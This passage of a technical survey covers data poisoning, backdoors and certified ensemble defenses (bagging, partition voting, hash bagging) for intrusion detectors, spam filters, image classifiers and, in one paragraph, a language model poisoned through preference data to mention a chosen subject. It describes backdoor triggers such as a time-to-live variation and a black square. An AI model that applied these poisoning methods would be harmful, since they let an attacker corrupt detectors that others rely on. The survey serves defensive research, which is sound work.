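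The 2026 test used images instead of security data, which may explain part of the difference. Both image collections have ten classes. If the flipped labels are spread over the nine wrong classes, the correct class can still win a vote when many labels are wrong. A spam filter has only one wrong class, which gets all the flipped labels. At 20%, the forests in the test by Anisetti and colleagues lost six to seven percentage points. So the image results are probably too optimistic for a spam filter or malware detector. The 2026 test also compared a forest with linear classifiers, so it doesn't show how much of the forest's stability comes from combining trees.

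### Backdoors and mislabeled traffic

Random label errors are a mild test of an ensemble because they affect its trees in different ways, whereas a backdoor leads all the trees to learn the same false rule. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a forest of 100 trees that classified network flows (summaries of the traffic between two computers) as attacks or normal use.

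Their trigger was the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet's header that stops packets from circulating forever. In normal traffic, this value almost always stays the same throughout a flow. The researchers changed it by one in the first packet of some attack flows and trained the forest to treat flows with such a variation as normal. They used two public collections of more than two million flows each. The value varied within only 7 of the original flows in one collection and within 965 in the other.

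The forest classified 99.0% of ordinary flows correctly in the first collection and 99.7% in the second, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. But the backdoor worked on 100% of the attack flows that carried the trigger in both collections, so voting among the forest's 100 trees gave no visible protection.

Neither kind of randomness was likely to help here. With enough planted examples, every replicate contains some. The trigger also changed several features at once, because the detector recorded the minimum, maximum, mean and variation of the time-to-live value. A tree that could not use one of these features at a particular split could often use another. Bachl and colleagues did not design the trigger to defeat voting, and it also worked at least 99.8% of the time on a neural network.

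They also noted that bagging cannot protect an operator who buys a finished model from a dishonest supplier, because the supplier controls the training. They instead pruned tree branches that clean validation data rarely or never reached. This almost eliminated the backdoor in the first collection, but about 30% of triggered attacks still succeeded in the second.

Apruzzese and colleagues tested a simpler way to get malicious traffic past a forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbor classifier, using data that included seven families of botnet malware. They assumed an attacker who can write to the server that stores the training data and wants to introduce a new variant of the malware. They lengthened malicious flows by 1 to 5 seconds, added up to 1,024 bytes and up to 10 packets, and put some of these flows into the training set labeled "benign". After retraining, all three detectors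 caught far fewer of the poisoned samples than before.

In a forest of fully grown trees, this result is almost unavoidable for a flow in the training set. A tree whose replicate contains the flow will usually return the flow's training label, and most full-size replicates contain it, so the majority votes "benign". The same would happen with bagged nearest-neighbor classifiers, so the attacker did not need to know that the detector was a forest.

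In a separate test, Apruzzese and colleagues made similar small changes to botnet flows after training and left the training data unchanged. Detection fell to about a third of its original rate. This was an evasion attack, so the result does not show how the forest handles poisoned training data. The two tests are easy to confuse because both altered the duration, bytes and packets of malicious flows.

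### When the attacker supplies some of the trees

*BRFID* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which several participants each train trees on their own network data and combine them into one forest. One participant labels attack traffic as benign, a form of label-flipping poisoning intended to lower the detection rate for attacks in general. This participant contributes 100 corrupted trees and the others contribute 200 honest ones, so the attacker controls a third of the votes without calculating any special points.

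If all 100 corrupted trees vote "benign", the forest detects an attack only when at least 151 of the 200 honest trees flag it. Without the corrupted trees, 101 would be enough. An attack that nearly every honest tree flags would still raise an alert, but one that only 60% of them flag would go undetected.

The honest participants' trees may also have few examples of some attack types to learn from. In the experiment, 60% of the examples of each attack type go mainly to one participant. If that participant is dishonest, the honest participants' trees have to learn that type from the remaining 40%, though with correct labels. If the participants instead pooled their data into one training set and bagged it, the wrong labels would reach every tree.

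## Training members on smaller or separate data, 2008 to 2026

Full-size bootstrap replicates all contain about the same share of poison, so the members of a bagged ensemble tend to fail together. Several research groups tried to avoid this by training each member on a separate or much smaller part of the data, so that a limited amount of poison could reach only some members. Since 2020, they have also proved how much poison such an ensemble can withstand on a given input.

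### Detectors that vote on their training data

In 2008, Cretu and colleagues used separately trained detectors to clean the traffic from which an intrusion detector learns. They expected any particular attack to appear only for a short time, because administrators soon patch or disconnect the infected machines. A detector trained on a few hours of traffic from another day would not have seen the attack and would probably find it abnormal. Their procedure was:

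1. Cut the recorded traffic into slices of a few hours each.
2. Train one detector, called a micro-model, on each slice.
3. Test every packet in a further stretch of traffic with all the micro-models.
4. For each packet, calculate the share of micro-models that label it abnormal.
5. Remove the packet if this share is above a threshold V.
6. Train a single detector on the remaining packets and use it to watch new traffic.

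The threshold V determines how widespread an attack can be and still get through. Suppose V is 0.35 and there are 100 micro-models. If an attack appears in 60 slices, the 40 micro-models trained on the other slices flag its packets, which is enough to remove them. If it appears in 70 slices, only 30 micro-models flag the packets, and they stay. A lower threshold would catch this attack too, but would also remove more traffic that is merely unusual.

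The researchers recorded 500 hours of traffic to three servers. They trained 100 micro-models on the first 300 hours, cleaned the next 100 hours and tested on the last 100. They tried this with PAYL and with Anagram, a detector that learns which short byte sequences occur in normal traffic.

| Detector and server | Attacks detected, before cleaning | After | False alarms, before cleaning | After |
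|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| PAYL, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| PAYL, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| PAYL, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram had missed every attack because its training traffic contained the same attacks. Cleaning that traffic fixed the problem with few additional false alarms. PAYL also detected more attacks after cleaning, but its false alarms on the first server rose to about 51,000 in 100 hours. The figures are somewhat favorable because the researchers used the threshold that gave the best detection, and the 70 to 99 attack packets per server came from only four attacks on forum software.

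### Attacks that last across many slices

Cretu and colleagues then put one attack packet into every slice and into the traffic to be cleaned. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server. All the micro-models had learned the packet as normal, so the vote could not remove it. An attacker can defeat the method by sending the same attack for long enough that it appears in every slice.

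An attack that changed its appearance each time did not have this effect. The researchers used a program that disguises malicious code to produce 2,100 variants. They put 20 different variants into each slice and the remaining 100 variants into the traffic to be cleaned. Every micro-model classified those 100 as abnormal, because most of their byte sequences were new.

To counter persistent attacks, the researchers proposed that sites exchange models of the traffic they had removed. When only one of the three servers was poisoned, this raised average detection on that server from about 45–52% to 100%. Deleting the byte sequences flagged as abnormal at other sites took less than half a minute but roughly doubled the false alarms, because traffic that is abnormal at one site may be legitimate at another. Retesting the training packets and building a new model avoided the extra false alarms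 but took 11 to 33 minutes. An attacker who can reach every site would still defeat this defense, and a dishonest site could cause the others to discard legitimate traffic.

The method also needed someone to choose the slice length and threshold. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues later studied how detectors perform when software handles this calibration and the regular updates.

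### One example, one vote

The experiments with time slices could not tell an operator how much poison a particular decision would withstand. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a way to calculate this. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate a hash for each training example, meaning a number that depends only on the example itself. For images, they added up the pixel values.
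2. Divide the hash by the number of members and use the remainder to choose a member. With 100 members, an example with the hash 1,207 always goes to member 7.
3. Train each member only on its own examples. Sort them first and fix the random seed, so that the same examples always produce the same member.
4. Take a vote. If two classes tie, choose the one with the lower number in the list of classes.

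Because a hash assigns each example to a member, inserting or deleting one example alters only one member's training set and therefore changes at most one vote. If the defender instead assigned examples to members in turn, an attacker who inserted one near the start would shift all the later ones to different members, and every vote could change.

In the worst case, that member switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two votes. The number of changes that the decision is guaranteed to withstand is therefore:

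(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the defender repeats the calculation for every rival class and takes the smallest result.

Suppose 70 of 100 members vote "spam" and 30 vote "good". After 19 changes, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the message is still classified as spam. After 20, the vote may be 50 to 50, and the class listed first wins the tie. The guarantee therefore covers 20 changes if "spam" is listed first, but only 19 if "good" is, which agrees with (70 − 30 − 1) / 2 = 19.5, rounded down.

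Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the attacker in effect deletes the original and inserts a new version that may go to a different member. A guarantee against 20 changes therefore covers only 10 altered examples.

The proof holds for any poison design and any type of member classifier. It assumes that a single poisoned example can control a member completely, which is usually too pessimistic.

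### What the vote costs in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color pictures in ten classes) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of changes to the training set despite which the ensemble provably still classifies at least half of the test images correctly.

| Data | Members | Training examples per member | Accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
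|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Digits suit this method unusually well. A member trained on only 20 of them is right half the time, but 3,000 such members make different mistakes, and their vote is right 93% of the time. The 509 changes are 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the best result is nine changes, or 0.018%, and using more members makes it worse. An ensemble can never withstand more changes than half its number of members, so a large guarantee requires many members, but adding members leaves each with less training data.

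The 3,000 digit classifiers take about 13.5 hours to train on one graphics processor, and the 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers take about 75 minutes. The members are independent, so a defender with several processors can train them in parallel.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. All members can then learn general features from the whole set of unlabeled images, and each needs only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 members, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for at least half the test images stayed the same with 392 labels changed. But it would not protect a spam filter from someone who sends new messages, because the unlabeled data would then include those messages.

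Later researchers also applied this kind of proof to data split by time. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes Temporal Aggregation, which trains members on data from different periods. The method's guarantee covers attacks that start too late or end too soon, but like the micro-models of 2008, it leaves a gap for a persistent attacker.

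### A guarantee for bagging with small samples

In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) kept bagging's random draws but made each sample far smaller than the training set. Their guarantee against poisoning holds for any learning algorithm the members use. They also proved that no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about that algorithm.

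The proof starts from the chance that a sample contains no poison, which is (1 − r/n)^k for k draws if an attacker modifies r of n training examples. In the worst case, every member that drew a modified example switches from the winner to the runner-up. Apart from tiny rounding terms, the decision is safe as long as:

1 − (1 − r/n)^k < (winner's share of the vote − runner-up's share) / 2

With a vote of 70% to 30%, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the condition holds only if fewer than a fifth of the samples contain poison. The limit is the same in partition voting, where 20 of 100 members must switch their votes to produce a tie. The table shows what the condition means for the 60,000 training images of MNIST if the vote is always 70% to 30%.

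| Draws per member | Samples containing at least one of 100 modified images | Modified images withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.9% | 444 |
| 100 | 15.4% | 133 |
| 1,000 | 81.1% | 13 |
| 10,000 | practically all | 1 |
| 60,000 | practically all | 0 |

The last row is Breiman's ordinary bagging, and its value would be 0 even if the vote were unanimous. A single modified image enters 63% of full-size replicates, and if all the members trained on them switched their votes, they would outvote the rest. So the proof covers a form of bagging quite different from the one Biggio and colleagues proposed as a defense in 2011, unless they also used small samples.

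The table makes small samples look better than they are because it assumes the same vote for every sample size. When members train on more examples, the winning class usually leads by a wider margin. Jia and colleagues found that larger samples gave higher accuracy without poison, but certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

Nobody can train a member on every possible sample, so the researchers trained 1,000 members and estimated the vote shares from them, as in an opinion poll. They calculated a lower limit for the winner's true share and an upper limit for the runner-up's, with 99.9% confidence that the limits were right for all 10,000 test images together. If the two limits overlapped, the ensemble gave no answer. These limits weaken the guarantee. By their formula, a measured vote of 700 to 300 gives limits of about 61% and 39%, which with 100 draws per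 member reduces the guarantee from 133 modified images to roughly 70.

With 100 draws per member, the ensemble reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST against an attacker who modifies, deletes or inserts 100 training images. That is about 0.17% of the training set, whereas the dictionary attack on SpamBayes used 1%. If an attacker inserts r examples into a training set of n, and each member trains on k draws, the guarantee holds when (1 + r/n)^k − 1 is less than the winner's lead. If 101 attack messages join 10,000 ordinary ones and the vote is 70% to 30%, each member can train on at most 33 messages. Those messages contain few of the words a filter needs to classify new mail, so the ensemble might well not produce a 70% to 30% vote.

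### One poisoned training set, many predictions

The certified accuracies above are calculated as if the attacker could prepare a different poisoned training set for every test input, but a real attacker has to cause all the errors with one set. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculated how many predictions a single poisoned set can change.

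Suppose an ensemble of five members, A to E, assigns each of three test inputs to one of two classes, and the attacker can corrupt one member.

| Input | Members that classify it correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | C, D, E |
| 3 | A, B, D |

Each input has a majority of three to two, so the attacker can change any one of the predictions, and guarantees computed separately for each input protect none of them. But no member appears in all three rows, so at least one prediction stays correct whichever member the attacker corrupts.

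With thousands of inputs, finding the most harmful choice is a hard search problem. Chen and colleagues solved it exactly within 100 seconds for two data sets with two classes each. For image collections with ten classes, they had to either cap the search time, at up to 20,000 seconds for ordinary bagging, or divide the test set into smaller groups.

They also proposed hash bagging, which uses hashes instead of random draws to choose each member's examples. If the samples together are as large as the training set, this is the same as partition voting. If they are larger, the defender uses several hash functions, and an inserted example reaches at most one member per function. The table gives certified accuracy for 20 members that each train on 5% of about 35,000 examples. As in partition voting, a modified example counts as two changes.

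| Changes | Bank data, ordinary bagging | Bank data, hash bagging | Electricity data, ordinary bagging | Electricity data, hash bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9% | 78.3% | 73.9% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 74.6% | 0% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 38.8% | 0% | 74.6% |

Ordinary bagging does so badly because chance distributes the examples unevenly. An example enters one of the 20 samples on average, but roughly ten of the 35,000 enter six or more, and two of those can together reach more than half of the members. Chen and colleagues find no protection against two changes because they let the attacker know which examples each member drew. Jia and colleagues can guarantee protection against 100 changes because their guarantee concerns the average over all possible draws.

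Counting the predictions together helped less than choosing the samples by hash. With five changes to the bank data, counting them together raised hash bagging's certified accuracy only from 38.2% to 38.8%. Five changes are a very small attack, about 0.014% of the training set.

### Random forests on separate parts of the data

The same voting guarantee applies to the 21 forests that Anisetti and colleagues trained on separate parts of their data, provided that a hash decides which forest gets each example. If all 21 forests agree, 10 insertions or deletions cannot change the decision. Ten messages are 0.34% of the Spambase training set, and the defense nearly doubled the error rate on clean e-mail.

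The guarantee would not cover the label-flipping attacks in the experiments. Flipping 10% of the labels changes 290 messages, so each forest, trained on about 138 messages, would receive around 14 wrong labels, give or take 3.5.

### Costs on a million images

Wang and Feizi tested partition voting on a much larger dataset, a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. To save computation, they made each member's neural network narrower as the number of members grew.

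| Members | Correct first guess | Correct class among 100 guesses | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Most changes any decision can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 1 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 3 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 8 |

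Training the ensemble took less time than training the single network, but classifying images took up to six times as long. The loss of accuracy is the bigger problem. With 16 members, the ensemble correctly classifies about a third as many images as the single network, in return for a guarantee that covers at most eight changes to the 1.28 million training images.

Easier tasks lose less accuracy, as the column for 100 guesses shows, and a spam filter has only two classes to separate. As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi suggest setting the number of members to the size of the training set divided by the number of examples a classifier needs to reach the desired accuracy. A defender can estimate the number of examples needed with little compute by training one classifier on a small part of the data before building the ensemble.

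Better algorithms may not remove this limit. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) still improved somewhat on partition voting by reusing each example in several members, following a fixed plan.

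### Attacks larger than the guarantee

An ensemble may also resist attacks much larger than its guarantee covers, since misleading a member often takes more than one bad example. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by adding a black square to some training images and changing their labels to one target class. The table shows how often the square then made the classifier choose that class.

| Black square | Poisoned images | One network | 16 members |
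|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

A network needs many examples to learn that a single black pixel matters. Splitting 1,281 poisoned images among 16 members gives each about 80, which is too few. The large square is easier to learn, and 24 images per member are enough. Dividing the data therefore helps if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples each member trains on, even though the poisoned fraction of each member's data stays the same.

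By this reasoning, dividing the data would do less against a dictionary attack, because SpamBayes's word scores depend on the shares of messages that contain each word, and those shares stay the same on average after the division. The hash helps by sending identical attack messages to the same member, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a different random word to each message.

Tests from 2026 have had mixed results. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compared one small language model with an ensemble of 20 after an attacker had manipulated 10% of the preference data, which records the answers people prefer. The attacker's aim was to make the model mention a chosen subject. For Starbucks, one of three subjects tested, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against the single model and 1.6% of the time against the ensemble. Results for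 the other two subjects were similar. No guarantee for an ensemble of 20 could cover this much poisoned data.

Malware detectors fared worse in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), which tested an attack on detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus software. Without a defense, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The paper tested several defenses, including partition voting with five members, and for most combinations of detector and defense the success rate stayed close to the undefended level. The poisoned files were valid programs that resembled normal training samples. The proof guarantees a five-member decision against at most two changes, so this result does not contradict it, but the result suggests that partition voting may give little protection beyond that guarantee.

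### Stronger guarantees from fewer members

Partition voting assumes that one bad example could control any member. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker must flip to change each member's vote.

For example, suppose four of five members label a message "spam", and changing their votes would take 12, 20, 35 and 50 flipped labels. The attacker has to change two votes to change the decision. The ordinary guarantee covers only one flipped label, because it assumes that two flipped labels could be enough. The attacker actually needs at least 12 + 20 = 32, so the decision withstands 31.

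On CIFAR-10, this approach with 10 members withstood up to 26.5% more flipped labels, for the median test image, than the ordinary calculation with 1,000 members. With fewer members, each can learn from 100 times as much data. The exact calculation applies to extremely wide neural networks, which are mathematically equivalent to a simpler kind of classifier. It covers only changed labels, not added data such as new messages from a spammer.

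Some data are too sparse to divide among many members. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applied partition voting to networks of linked items, in which an attacker may change both labels and links. Each member needed enough of both, so the defender could use only about 10 members, and the ensemble had almost no useful certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

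### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate shows that an answer will not change, but the answer may still be wrong. Suppose a new kind of spam resembles office mail, and 70 of 100 members label it "good" because none was trained on anything like it. The vote has the same lead as in the earlier example, so the guarantee protects the wrong answer against 19 or 20 changes. Certified accuracy excludes such errors, but calculating it requires known labels, which an operator does not have for new messages.

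The guarantee also holds only if the amount of poison stays within the stated limit, and the operator usually doesn't know how much there is. If a decision withstands 20 changes and the training set already contains 12 attack messages, removing them would not alter the answer, so they did that decision no harm. But 101 attack messages may have produced both the wrong answer and the wide lead in votes that appears to protect it.

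Anything all members share needs separate protection. Jia and colleagues improved results on CIFAR-10 by giving every member features from a network trained earlier on other images, and they assumed nobody had poisoned that network. If someone had, the same fault would reach every member, however carefully the defender divided the remaining data.

The guarantees also do not stop evasion. If a spammer rewrites a message, the ensemble votes on it as a new input, and the new guarantee may be for the answer "good". Wang and Feizi point out that backdoors are a partial exception, because the guarantee covers an input with the trigger added, as long as the trigger would not have worked without poisoned training examples.
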